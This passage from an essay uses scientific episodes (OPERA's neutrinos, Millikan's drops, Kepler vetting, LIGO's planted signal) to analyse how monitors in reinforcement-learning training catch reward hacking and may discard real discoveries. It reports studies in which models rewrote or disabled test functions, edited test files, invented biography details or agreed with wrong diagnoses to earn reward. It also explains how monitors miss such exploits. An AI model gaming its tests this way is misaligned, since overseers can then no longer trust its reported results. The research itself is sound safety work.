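*Realtime search for compact binary mergers* (2020) reran the 2017 data with the settings of one search program from LIGO's next observing run. The program's filter still flagged the Livingston data around the glitch, but the designers had since enabled the program to report a strong signal from a single detector, so it detected GW170817 from Hanford's data alone. It estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate only once in about a billion years. That figure extrapolates from months of data, but even a much higher rate would have justified an alert.

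### Gamma Cephei: a planet explained away

A planet pulls its star back and forth slightly as it orbits, and astronomers can detect this motion as a small, regular change in the colour of the star's light. Jupiter changes the Sun's velocity by about 13 metres per second in each direction over a 12-year cycle. In the early 1970s, measurements of a star's velocity typically had errors of about 1,000 metres per second. A Canadian team reduced the error to roughly 13 metres per second by passing starlight through a cell of hydrogen fluoride gas, whose known spectral lines provided a fixed scale. The team observed 29 stars for 12 years, starting in 1980.

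In 1988 the team reported that the star Gamma Cephei had a faint companion star. Besides the motion caused by this companion, the team found a smaller variation in Gamma Cephei's velocity, of about 25 metres per second, that repeated every 2.7 years, and attributed it to a "probable third body". This would have been the first detection of a planet outside the solar system. By 1992 the team had 11 years of data, and the variation was clearer, with a period of 2.52 years. But the team now concluded that the star's rotation was the more likely cause, since active regions on a rotating star can imitate the effect of a planet.

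Walker (2008), who led the team, recalls in *The First High-Precision Radial Velocity Search for Extra-Solar Planets* that rotation seemed only "slightly more plausible" at the time. The table lists the reasons for doubt and what astronomers later learned about each.

| Reason for doubt in 1992 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Gamma Cephei seemed to be a giant star, a type whose velocity often varies by itself | It is a smaller subgiant |
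| A calcium line in its spectrum, a sign of magnetic activity, seemed to vary with nearly the same period | The variation was present only from 1986 to 1992, while the ripple continued throughout |
| The companion star's orbit seemed to take about 30 years, so a planet's orbit might be unstable | The companion takes about 67 years, and the planet's orbit can be stable |
| Astronomers did not expect a Jupiter-like planet to survive so close to a large star | Astronomers had found planets around other giant stars by 2003 |

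Scepticism was reasonable given the field's history. In the 1960s another astronomer had claimed to find planets around Barnard's Star and other nearby stars. Walker notes that jumps in those measurements coincided with dates when staff removed the telescope's main lens for cleaning.

The Canadian team kept its observations of Gamma Cephei and published the velocities. In its final paper, in 1995, the team reported no strong evidence for planets around any of the stars it had observed, but still listed Gamma Cephei as a candidate. Later that year, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced a planet around 51 Pegasi, and that planet became famous as the first found around a Sun-like star.

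Meanwhile, a group at the McDonald Observatory in Texas had been observing Gamma Cephei since 1988. In *A Planetary Companion to gamma Cephei A*, Hatzes, Cochran and colleagues (2003) combined the group's measurements with the published Canadian ones and found that the ripple had kept the same size and period from 1981 to 2002. Walker was a co-author. McDonald Observatory (2002) had announced the result in October 2002, ten years after the Canadian team had favoured rotation as the explanation and 14 years after it had first suggested a planet.

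Hatzes and colleagues also found that the star's brightness and the shapes of its spectral lines did not vary with the ripple. Both should have varied if activity on the star had caused it. They argue that the calcium line varied with a different period, 781 days instead of 906, but this is weak evidence because the uncertainty was 116 days. The calcium variation also stopped while the ripple continued, which is stronger evidence. *News From The Gamma Cephei Planetary System* (Endl, Cochran and colleagues, 2011) strongly confirmed the signal with eight more years of data.

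Hatzes and colleagues think that careful measurements of the star itself could have confirmed the planet in 1988, seven years before the discovery at 51 Pegasi. This is probably optimistic, because the ripple had repeated fewer than three times by then, and its steadiness over eight cycles later became the best evidence that a planet was causing it.

A suspicious feature that accompanies a success, as the calcium signal accompanied the ripple, may be unrelated to it. Astronomers had to wait years for the two signals to diverge, but a trainer can often test the connection at once by removing the suspicious step from a program and scoring the program again.

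### Fast radio bursts and the microwave oven

In 2007 the astronomer Duncan Lorimer and colleagues reported a single, very bright radio pulse in *A Bright Millisecond Radio Burst of Extragalactic Origin*. It lasted less than 5 milliseconds. The Parkes telescope in Australia had recorded it in 2001, but it had gone unnoticed in the stored data. The pulse's high frequencies arrived before its low ones, as happens when radio waves pass through electrons in space. The delay was much too long for the electrons in our own galaxy to explain, so Lorimer and colleagues concluded that the burst came from far outside it. They searched 90 hours of further observations and found no other burst.

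Four years later, Sarah Burke-Spolaor and colleagues reported 16 pulses from Parkes with a similar pattern of delays, which they named perytons. The Parkes receiver observed 13 neighbouring patches of sky at once. A distant source should appear in only one or a few of these, but the perytons appeared in all 13, so they had to come from on or near the ground.

Nobody deleted the Lorimer burst, but some astronomers now suspected that it was interference too. The base rate made this suspicion reasonable, because if 16 of 17 pulses with this pattern were interference, the pattern alone was poor evidence of a distant source. The number of patches in which a pulse appeared was better evidence, and the Lorimer burst had appeared in only a few.

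In 2013 Dan Thornton and colleagues reported four more bursts detected at Parkes. In 2014 Laura Spitler and colleagues reported one detected by the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, which could not have been caused by a fault peculiar to Parkes. In 2017 astronomers traced repeated bursts from the Arecibo source to a small galaxy about three billion light-years away. Wider acceptance of these fast radio bursts came about six years after Lorimer's paper, and the first identification of a host galaxy came about ten years after it.

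In 2015, Emily Petroff and colleagues traced the perytons to microwave ovens in *Identifying the Source of Perytons at the Parkes Radio Telescope*. A new interference monitor showed that three perytons had coincided with radio emission at the frequency these ovens use. The researchers then produced perytons deliberately by opening the door of a running oven at the observatory, which worked only when the telescope was pointing at a suitable angle.

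Once Petroff and colleagues knew what caused the perytons, they could also show that the ovens on the site could not have produced the Lorimer burst. Some astronomers had suspected interference in both cases, but it explained only the perytons. Similarly, someone who works out exactly how an exploit earns its reward in training can test other successes for the same flaw, instead of rejecting everything that looks like the exploit.

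## Errors, selective discarding and filters whose losses were measured

In September 2011, physicists announced that particles called neutrinos seemed to have travelled faster than light. They had timed more than 16,000 of them and spent months looking for a fault, but the result was an error.

### OPERA's early neutrinos

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent neutrinos through 730 kilometres of rock to the OPERA detector at Gran Sasso in Italy. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. The team estimated a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds, from the limited number of neutrinos, and a systematic error of 7.4 nanoseconds, from the equipment and method. The combined error was 10.1 nanoseconds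 (the square root of 6.9² + 7.4²), so the result was 6.0 standard deviations from zero. Normally distributed errors of that size would produce a gap this large in only about two of every billion experiments.

That probability is reliable only if the list of possible errors behind it is accurate. In that list, the team allowed an error of 1 nanosecond for the optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to OPERA's underground clock. The team had measured the fibre's delay in 2006 and 2007. In December 2011 it measured the delay again and found it was 73.2 nanoseconds longer. By February 2012, the team had traced the difference to a badly connected cable. Too little light reached the clock's receiver, so the electronics took longer to register each pulse. This made the clock run late, so the neutrinos seemed to arrive early.

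The clock had a second fault, which partly offset the first. Its oscillator ran fast by about one part in eight million, which made some neutrinos look up to 74 nanoseconds late. After the team corrected both faults, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early with a statistical error of 7.4, which is consistent with the speed of light.

More data would have made the false result look stronger. Four times as many neutrinos would have halved the statistical error and raised the significance from 6.0 to 7.4 standard deviations, but the timing error from the loose cable would have remained. Comparisons within the data didn't reveal that error either. The team compared day with night, summer with spring and autumn, and strong beams with weak ones, and found no significant differences because the cable delayed the clock by about the same amount in all of them.

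In autumn 2011 the team repeated the experiment with pulses only three nanoseconds long. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, measurements of about 20 neutrinos from these pulses matched the earlier result. This ruled out a mistake about when the neutrinos had left CERN, but the new measurements used the same cable and clock, so they repeated the equipment's error, as rerunning a program with a faulty timer would.

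### The measurements that settled it

ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, received its time signal through a separate fibre. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses. On average, they arrived 0.3 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 4.9 and a systematic error of 9.0. Because the ICARUS clock was sound, these seven neutrinos were better evidence than the 16,111 that OPERA had timed with a faulty one. But the two experiments shared the GPS link between CERN and Gran Sasso, so ICARUS could not have revealed a fault in that link.

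An earlier ICARUS test relied on an argument by the theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. ICARUS looked for such pairs and found none, which limited any excess speed to about a thousandth of what OPERA had reported. The test needed no clock, so it shared none of OPERA's timing equipment.

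Physicists could also date the fault. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, used muons (particles from cosmic rays) that had crossed both OPERA and LVD, a detector about 160 metres away. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) counts 306 of them in about 1,200 days of data. The time difference between the two detectors jumped around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when technicians reconnected the cable. The fault therefore affected all the neutrino data, which the team collected from 2009 to 2011. The check was possible because the muon data had been stored, although nobody had recorded it for this purpose.

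CERN sent more short pulses in May 2012. In a follow-up to the original paper, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) reported that OPERA's neutrinos arrived 0.6 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 0.4 and a systematic error of 3.0. *Measurement of the velocity of neutrinos from the CNGS beam* (2012) reported that LVD detected 48 neutrinos whose speed was compatible with that of light. In June, CERN announced that the measurements from all four detectors at Gran Sasso were consistent with the speed of light.

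CERN's research director said that this was "what we all expected deep down." Physicists had good reason to expect it. Neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had reached Earth within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years earlier, though they had much less energy than CERN's neutrinos. Even so, the OPERA team published the anomaly and asked others to test it, much as a training filter might hold a result for a check. Within nine months, physicists had a correct measurement and an explanation of the false one.

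### Millikan's missing drops

A century earlier, the American physicist Robert Millikan left out many measurements while telling readers he had left out none. In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant* (1913), he measured the electric charge on single drops of oil. He timed each drop as it fell between two metal plates and as an electric field pulled it upwards, then calculated its charge from the two speeds. The charges were whole multiples of one unit, the charge of an electron.

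Millikan wrote that the published drops were "not a selected group" but all those he had studied in 60 consecutive days. Allchin (1992) explains in *Flirting with Fraud* that Millikan's notebooks record 175 drops, of which the paper includes 58. The first 68 date from before 13 February 1912, when the published series began, so Millikan's claim may not have covered them. Even so, the paper omits 49 of the remaining 107.

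In *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978), the historian Gerald Holton compared Millikan's notebooks with his paper. Millikan had written comments such as "Publish this Beautiful one" and "Error high will not use" beside his calculations. According to Allchin, Holton concluded that Millikan had apparently chosen drops that supported what he already believed.

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin took a milder view. In *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results* (1998), he points out that "experimenters never use all of their data in producing a result". Franklin had earlier recalculated the electron's charge from various selections of Millikan's raw data and found that the value hardly changed. He also found that Millikan had left out drops that agreed with his expectations as well as drops that disagreed.

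Millikan had experimental reasons for many of the omissions. His notebooks record air currents, an uncertain voltage, and a drop pushed about by random collisions with air molecules. He left out twelve drops because their calculation needed a correction he did not trust. Allchin suggests that Millikan was still testing his equipment when he measured the first 68 drops.

David Goodstein, a physicist at Caltech, went further in defending Millikan. According to APS Physics' *Landmarks—Millikan Measures the Electron's Charge*, Goodstein concluded that Millikan excluded drops because their observations were incomplete, not because of the charges they implied. This probably explains many of the exclusions but not all of them. Millikan wrote beside one drop with an erratic charge that it "could not have been an oil drop", so he seems to have rejected that drop because of its charge. His statement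 that he had excluded no drops was false even if every exclusion was justified.

Millikan's safest exclusions were those he made before he calculated the charge, because the result could not have influenced them. A trainer can take the same precaution by asking reviewers to judge whether a program is legitimate before they see its reward.

### Why restoring the drops changes so little

Every good drop measured the same quantity, so Millikan could discard half of them without changing his result much. If someone takes 107 normally distributed readings and keeps only the 58 nearest the middle, the average stays almost the same, but the spread shrinks to about 41% of its true size. Millikan's selection was much less systematic, but Franklin found that his omissions also made the measurements look more consistent than they were.

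Millikan reported an error of 0.2%, but his result was about half a percent from the modern value, mainly because he had used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Including the drops he left out would not have corrected this, because he used the same figure for every drop.

Millikan's rival Felix Ehrenhaft resisted discarding any run, yet he reported charges smaller than an electron's. Most physicists eventually sided with Millikan.

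Millikan's success is weak support for filtering rollouts, though, because his drops were interchangeable and rollouts are not.

### Why famous cases give no error rate

Historians write about few ordinary errors, so a reader who relies on their histories can badly overestimate how often anomalies are real. Suppose scientists in some field set aside 10,000 anomalies, ten of which are real. Historians later write about eight of the real ones, because those led to discoveries, and about two of the 9,990 errors. A reader of all ten histories would find that 80% of the anomalies in them were real, when only 0.1% of the original 10,000 were.

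In another field, 1,000 of the 10,000 anomalies might be real, and historians might still write about eight of those and two errors. Real anomalies would be a hundred times as common, but the reader would see the same mixture of stories and couldn't use it to tell the two fields apart.

The ozone hole became famous because the low readings were real. If a broken instrument had caused them, an engineer would have repaired it and few people would have heard of them. OPERA's error is famous because the team announced its result before finding the loose cable, but most physicists who find a loose cable do so before they publish. Discoveries that somebody discarded and nobody made again are missing from the record.

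A filter's false alarm rate is the share of genuine results that it rejects. This is different from the share of its rejections that are genuine. Suppose a filter rejects 100 of 1,000 genuine results and 99,000 of 100,000 errors. Its false alarm rate is 10%, but only about 0.1% of its rejections are genuine. Calculating either fraction requires counting cases that are missing from historical records. Some scientists have solved this problem by planting cases whose answers they already know.

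### Kepler's planted and impossible planets

NASA's Kepler telescope, launched in 2009, watched about 200,000 stars over four years for transits, the slight dips in brightness when a planet passes in front of its star. Detector noise and changes in the stars can look like transits. The final search produced 34,032 possible signals, according to *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020). A program called the Robovetter reduced these to 8,054 objects of interest and then to 4,034 planet candidates.

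Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, measured both kinds of mistake the Robovetter program made. To find out how many real planets it wrongly rejected, the team added artificial transits to the telescope's images and ran the usual search. The Robovetter then judged thousands of the artificial transits the search found, and the share it accepted is called its completeness.

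To find out how many false signals it accepted, the team needed data that contained noise but no detectable planets. It made some by inverting each star's brightness record, which turned real transits into brief brightenings, so anything that still looked like a transit had to be false. It made more by scrambling the order of the observations, so that a real planet's dips no longer came at regular intervals. The catalogue's reliability is the share of accepted candidates that are not such false signals.

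The table converts the published completeness and reliability into losses and errors.

| Type of signal | Real transits the Robovetter rejected | Accepted candidates that were noise |
|---|---|---|
| Orbits shorter than 100 days | less than 15% | less than 2% |
| Weak signals from Sun-like stars, orbits of 200 to 500 days | 23.3% | 49.5% |

The second row covers the signals most like those of an Earth-like planet, and the vetting was much worse there. For every 100 candidates it accepted, about 50 were real, and it rejected about 15 other real ones. The average for the whole catalogue would not have shown this. A monitor for rollouts may likewise perform well on ordinary successes and badly on the few that could be discoveries.

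The measurements also had limits. The team tuned many of the Robovetter's tests on the same simulated data, which can make a filter look better than it is. The artificial transits had the shapes that astronomers expected, so the completeness figure does not apply to planets that produce unfamiliar signals. Inverted data measure only errors caused by noise, so the reliability figure does not cover pairs of background stars that imitate a planet by eclipsing each other.

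Earlier Kepler catalogues had relied partly on human judgment, but Thompson and colleagues needed a fully automatic process to treat real and simulated signals identically. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) reports that completeness varied significantly from one version of the software to the next. A trainer who changes the monitor, or whose model starts writing different kinds of rollouts, should therefore measure the losses again.

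### LIGO's secret signal

Kepler's tests measured a program, but in many experiments people make the final decision. The physicists who ran the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors wanted to test the whole process, including themselves, so they agreed to let a few colleagues secretly add false signals to the data. According to LIGO, there might be one signal, several or none, and the answer would stay in a sealed "Blind Injection Envelope" until the analysis was complete.

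On 16 September 2010, the detectors recorded what looked like a neutron star spiralling into a black hole, a signal that became known as the Big Dog. Jonah Kanner, then a graduate student, recalls in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It* that an automatic message woke him at 2:40 a.m. The collaboration alerted telescopes around the world, analysed the signal for nearly six months and approved a paper announcing the discovery. The managers then revealed that the signal was fake, as Fairhurst describes in *The Big Dog "GW event"!*. They opened the envelope containing this information on 14 March 2011, according to Laser Focus World's *False alarm raises integrity of LIGO report*.

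The physicists knew throughout that the signal might have been planted, but they had to treat it as real. The test showed that they could recognise a first detection in their field and agree to publish it. It could not show how often they would do so, because a team able to recognise only one such signal in twenty would still have had a 5% chance of passing.

The results also differed between search methods. In the search for merging stars, which compares the data with calculated signals, noise was estimated to produce such a strong candidate only once in 7,000 years (Hayama, 2011). In a more general search for bursts, which does not need a calculated signal, the estimate was once in 3.27 years. The threshold for that search was once in eight years, so it produced no detection. The physicists could recognise this signal easily because they knew what to look for. To detect a signal of an unforeseen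 shape, they would have had to rely on the general search, which missed this one.

The planted signal was faulty because old software had reversed its sign in one data stream. Planted cases need checking too, or the test may measure mistakes made in planting them.

### Random samples at the Large Hadron Collider

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons can cross 40 million times a second. The experiments can't store all the data, so automatic filters called triggers choose a few thousand crossings a second for permanent storage and discard nearly everything else. Unlike the ozone team, physicists can't go back to a discarded collision years later.

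The experiments therefore also keep a small random sample of crossings, regardless of what the triggers select. Physicists can run a trigger on this sample to see which crossings it would have discarded. They don't have to guess what a discovery would look like, but the method works poorly for very rare events. If an event occurs once in a million discarded crossings, physicists would need a random sample of about three million of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one example.

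Physicists at CMS, one of the collider's two largest experiments, have also trained neural networks on randomly kept data to recognise ordinary collisions. Since 2024, CMS has used such networks as anomaly triggers, which save collisions that look unusual. A novelty score for rollouts could work the same way.

### Measuring what a reward filter loses

To measure a filter's false alarm rate on discoveries, a trainer could add rollouts that achieve the intended goal by unusual methods and that people have already checked. These would be mixed unmarked with the ordinary rollouts, and the trainer would count how many the filter flagged. The trainer should leave the added rollouts out of the update, because the model did not write them.

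If the monitor passes all of 60 planted discoveries, the trainer can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 5% of discoveries like them. The 60 should use different methods, because a monitor that recognises one method may recognise every variation of it. Famous discoveries are poor tests of a language-model monitor, since they were probably in its training data. Planted discoveries include only surprises that somebody has already thought of, so the monitor may do worse on a new strategy.

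Tasks that no honest attempt can pass would serve the same purpose as Kepler's inverted data. For example, a trainer could give the model a programming problem whose tests require an answer that contradicts the instructions. Any rollout that passes must have ignored the instructions to satisfy the tests, and the share of these rollouts that the monitor fails to flag is its miss rate for this kind of exploit.

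The trainer should also audit the filter by checking a random sample of flagged rollouts. Suppose the filter has flagged 10,000 rollouts, and four of the 200 the trainer audits prove legitimate. The best estimate is that the filter has removed 200 legitimate rollouts, although with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500. The estimated share of legitimate rollouts, 2%, is well below the 1/11 threshold from the earlier example, so discarding flagged rollouts would look like the right policy on average.

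That average could still hide a serious loss. If 40 of the 10,000 flagged rollouts are discoveries and the filter let only ten other discoveries through, it has removed 80% of them. An audit of 200 flagged rollouts would have a 45% chance of containing none of the 40. The trainer could improve the odds by auditing a larger share of the flagged rollouts that use unfamiliar methods and adjusting the estimates for the uneven sampling. The planted surprises would help more, because a filter that removes 80% of discoveries should flag about 48 of the 60 if the plants resemble real discoveries.

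## Training experiments: removing or penalising flagged successes

Several research groups have trained models on tasks with a known scoring flaw, which let them count the rollouts that exploited it. They could then compare filters by how well each stopped the exploit and how much the model still learned.

### A model that can replace its own tests

*Steering RL Training* is the most detailed comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A correct program earned a reward of 3, and any properly formatted answer earned another 0.5. Each run lasted 200 GRPO steps, with 16 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem.

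The model could cheat by writing its own version of the function that tested its programs. The prompt named this function but did not state that the model could replace it. In some rollouts, the model wrote a version that did nothing. In others, its version printed the results without checking them or checked only the easy examples in the problem statement. The researchers counted a rollout as an exploit if its program passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

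The model almost never tried this exploit before training, but after training without a filter it exploited the flaw on about 79% of attempts at new problems. In another 14%, it replaced the tests but also solved the problem. A model trained on the same problems without the flaw almost never exploited it, so the prompt alone did not cause the behaviour.

The researchers tried each filter in three runs with different random seeds. They measured how often the trained model exploited the flaw, and how many of 113 new problems it solved when the flaw was absent.

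### Why screening leaks even with a perfect monitor

The researchers could build a perfect monitor here because they could run the real tests on every program. They subtracted 3 from the reward of each flagged rollout, so an exploit earned 0.5, the same as a well-formatted failure.

With the perfect monitor, the penalty kept exploits at about 0% and screening kept them at 0.9%. Both models also solved more problems than the model trained without the flaw. The researchers had not expected this and have no firm explanation. They suggest that exploits may tend to accompany poor reasoning, in which case removing them would improve the rest of the training data.

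It is also surprising that exploits still occurred under screening, since no exploit ever contributed to an update. *Steering RL Training* attributes this to some rollouts that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. The monitor treated these as correct, so training reinforced everything in them, including replacing the tests. Rollouts that replaced the tests became more common, and some of them were exploits.

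A made-up group of sixteen rollouts shows why a penalty works better than screening. Suppose ten are exploits that replace the tests, four fail, and two solve the problem, though one of these two also replaces the tests. Screening removes the ten exploits and leaves each solution with an advantage of +1.41, so training reinforces the one remaining rollout that replaced the tests. With the penalty, the ten exploits stay in the group with an advantage of −0.38 each. The eleven rollouts that replaced the tests then have a combined advantage of −1.13, so training discourages this behaviour overall.

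In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with a language model as the scorer and added a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They measured how strongly the feature correlated with good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. On one set of tasks, the model began to exploit the bonus at step 116 when the feature was slightly more common in good answers, and at step 478 when it was much less common in them. The order was the same on a second set of tasks. There were only six such runs, but they support the idea that a model picks up a bad habit faster when the habit accompanies real success.

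In a 2025 LessWrong post, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout showed that training only on honest answers can teach a model to exploit flaws. They had a model write answers under a prompt that encouraged exploits, kept only the honest answers, and trained the model on those without the prompt. The model then exploited flaws more often. The reasoning in those answers may have been the cause, since half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning, but the same problem applies there, because a filter that judges only the final answer keeps whatever reasoning led to it.

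### What false alarms cost

To imitate worse monitors, the researchers randomly reversed some of the perfect monitor's verdicts, which gave accuracies of 90% and 70%. They also tested two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The other was a judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which read each answer and replied 1 or 0.

Models solved fewer problems after training when the monitor was less accurate. The correlation between a monitor's accuracy and the trained model's performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than models trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3 points).

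When the monitor is wrong, screening only leaves the model with less data. *Steering RL Training* points out that a penalty does more damage because it also discourages the good parts of a program.

The penalty can also do harm in groups that would otherwise have no effect on training, such as sixteen equal failures. If the monitor wrongly flags one failure, its reward falls from 0.5 to −2.5 and its advantage becomes −3.87. The model then learns to avoid an honest attempt that was no worse than the others. With a 10% false alarm rate, 81% of such groups contain at least one false alarm. With screening, none of these groups would affect training.

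During training, the judge caught about 85 to 95% of exploits, but only about 50% of its verdicts were right. If it caught 90% and exploits made up 5% of rollouts, that accuracy would mean it flagged about 52% of legitimate rollouts and only one flag in twelve was correct. Some of these false alarms were probably correct programs that also replaced the tests. On examples set aside before training, the judge's accuracy was 67% if such programs counted as legitimate and 84% if they counted as exploits.

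Even with this judge, penalising flagged successes gave some protection against exploits. When flagged successes were screened out instead, two of the three runs ended with widespread exploitation. Under both methods, models learned much less about programming than those trained with the probe or the perfect monitor.

A filter that removes too many rollouts can also give the exploits it misses more influence. In one run, the probe screened out more than half of all rollouts. Correct answers were rare, so the few exploits that got through were often the only high-scoring rollouts left, and they soon dominated the updates.

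Penalties failed in a different way. In one run with the 90% accurate monitor, exploits reached about a fifth of all rollouts. The nine in ten exploits that the monitor caught earned 0.5 after a penalty of 3, and the one in ten it missed earned the full 3.5. The average was 0.8, still more than the 0.5 for an ordinary failure, so training continued to favour exploits over failures. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1 but made every false alarm more harmful.

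Exploits exceeded 20% in four of the fifteen screening runs with all five monitors and in one of the fifteen penalty runs. This is weak evidence that penalties are safer, because a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time if the two methods were equally good.

### Ten seeds and monitors that did not know the exploit

A year later, the same researchers published a larger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). It used ten seeds for each setting and doubled the length of the programming runs to 400 steps. The results were less encouraging. With a standard probe or judge and a penalty, most runs still ended in reward hacking. Models trained with the probe solved slightly fewer problems than before training.

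The monitors also had less information about the exploit than in the earlier study. In 2025, the probe was trained on examples of rollouts that exploited the tests, and the judge was told to look for replacement of the test function. In 2026, the standard probe was trained on other kinds of data, and the judge's instructions did not mention the flaw. Trainers are in this second situation when nobody has anticipated the exploit. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of the actual exploit, it again suppressed exploitation.

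Wong and colleagues also compared realistic monitors with simulated ones that made random errors. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than realistic monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A realistic monitor may miss the same kind of exploit every time, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random errors don't. Monitors can therefore lose accuracy during training. Penalties made this problem worse for probes, so Wong and colleagues recommend using probes with screening.

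They also recommend setting monitors to catch more exploits even if this causes more false alarms. Part of the evidence is that runs with larger penalties in the first 20 steps, relative to the other rewards, were less likely to end in exploitation (a correlation of −0.65). Exploits are extremely rare in those steps, so nearly all of the early penalties must have been false alarms. The monitors that best prevented exploitation therefore also penalised the most honest work.

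Exploitation was also less common with easier problems. All ten runs without a monitor ended in exploitation when the model could initially solve about 20% of the training problems, but only six did when it could solve 49%.

The benchmark's rewards show why easier problems should also help a monitored run. Let a be the probability that the monitor judges any rollout correctly, and s the probability that an honest attempt solves the problem. With a penalty of 3, the average rewards are

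exploit: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

An exploit earns more than an honest attempt whenever the model's solve rate, s, is below 2(1 − a), where a is the monitor's accuracy. That threshold is 20% with a 90% accurate monitor and 60% with a 70% accurate one. Wong and colleagues give the example of a 90% accurate monitor and a solve rate of 35%, where an exploit earns 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25.

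An exploit's average reward is only a rough guide to what happens in a run, because it matters only after the model has found the exploit. In the 2025 benchmark, the one penalty run with widespread exploitation used the 90% accurate monitor, while all three runs with the 70% accurate monitor avoided it. With three seeds, luck plays a large part in whether the model finds the exploit.

Wong and colleagues then applied their recommendations to two other tasks. In one, a model answered medical questions and could earn part of the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge reduced this behaviour by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, without lowering performance. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points and lowered performance by 1.2. In the other task, the model wrote biographies and could score well by inventing details. The improved judge reduced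 such exploits by 86.2 points, but the probe by only 9. Across all their experiments, no method completely prevented exploitation without lowering performance.

### Why lost discoveries do not appear in these results

These false alarms were all on ordinary correct answers or ordinary failures. None of the studies measured how many discoveries a filter removed. The programming benchmark could hardly have measured this, because it gave a correct program the same reward of 3 whether the program used a textbook method or a new and much faster one.

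A lost discovery would also be hard to see in the performance figures. If a filter suppressed a method that would have let the model solve one more of the 113 test problems, performance would be only 0.9 percentage points lower. The confidence interval for the difference between screening and penalties was about four points wide.

Simulated monitors probably make the risk of losing discoveries look smaller than it is, because their errors are random and a discovery that recurs will soon go unflagged. A realistic monitor may flag the same discovery every time, and these experiments give no estimate of how often that happens.

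*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) comes close to measuring Anscombe's premium, the performance a rule loses when all the data are good. It compares a judge's penalty with methods that reduce a suspicious rollout's advantage, and also tests them on programming tasks without a flaw. On those tasks, the models' first-attempt solve rates differed by no more than chance would produce. This is good evidence that such filters need not harm ordinary learning, but they could still have removed a few rare methods, since that would barely affect the average.

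Other researchers have used rules that treat an extreme score as suspicious in itself. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combines six detectors for games, simulated robots and other tasks. One detector flags any score more than three times the interquartile range (the distance between the upper and lower quartiles) above the upper quartile. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes, and 78.4% of the episodes the combined system flagged were exploits. About one flag in five was therefore false, but this figure does not separate new strategies from ordinary good episodes.

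### Exact detection in Countdown-Code

A filter needs no guesswork if a program can verify every answer exactly. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task from a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both its solution file and the file that tested it, so it could earn the reward by making the test accept anything or by changing the target. The researchers could check the arithmetic separately, so they always knew whether a success was real.

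The main experiments began by training the models to imitate 15,599 successful answers from a stronger model, o4-mini. About 1.2% of those answers were exploits. During the reinforcement learning that followed, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, came to exploit the test in most of its answers.

Khalifa and colleagues tried several remedies on this model. All of them reduced exploits to below 20% of answers, but their effects on real performance differed greatly.

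| Remedy | Effect on real performance |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to change the test | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction not to change the test | Settled near 40% |
| Instruction to exploit during training, removed afterwards | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty for exploits | Recovered and kept improving |
| Removing exploits from the imitation data | Reached about 78%, the best result |

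Khalifa and colleagues found that, among the remedies they applied during reinforcement learning, penalties preserved real performance best. This is compatible with the Qwen3-4B benchmark, where penalties harmed performance more than screening did. Khalifa and colleagues compared penalties mainly with changes to the prompt and did not test screening during reinforcement learning. Their detector also made no mistakes, because every exploit involved editing a file in a forbidden way, so it raised none of the false alarms that made penalties harmful in the Qwen3-4B benchmark.

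The penalties were also mild. An exploit received a reward of 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25 instead of 1, while a failure received 0. In a group of eight with one exploit and seven failures, the exploit has an advantage of +2.65 whatever the penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The penalty changes the exploit's advantage only when the group also contains honest solutions. In a group with four honest solutions, one exploit and three failures, that advantage is +0.33 with the smallest penalty and −0.59 with the largest. This may be why larger penalties suppressed exploits more effectively.

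Removing fewer than 200 bad examples before reinforcement learning began was the best remedy. It worked because the model had hardly any tendency to exploit the test on its own. In the Qwen3-4B benchmark, the model found the exploit during reinforcement learning, so cleaning the earlier data would not have prevented it.

### A filter that keeps the highest and lowest rewards

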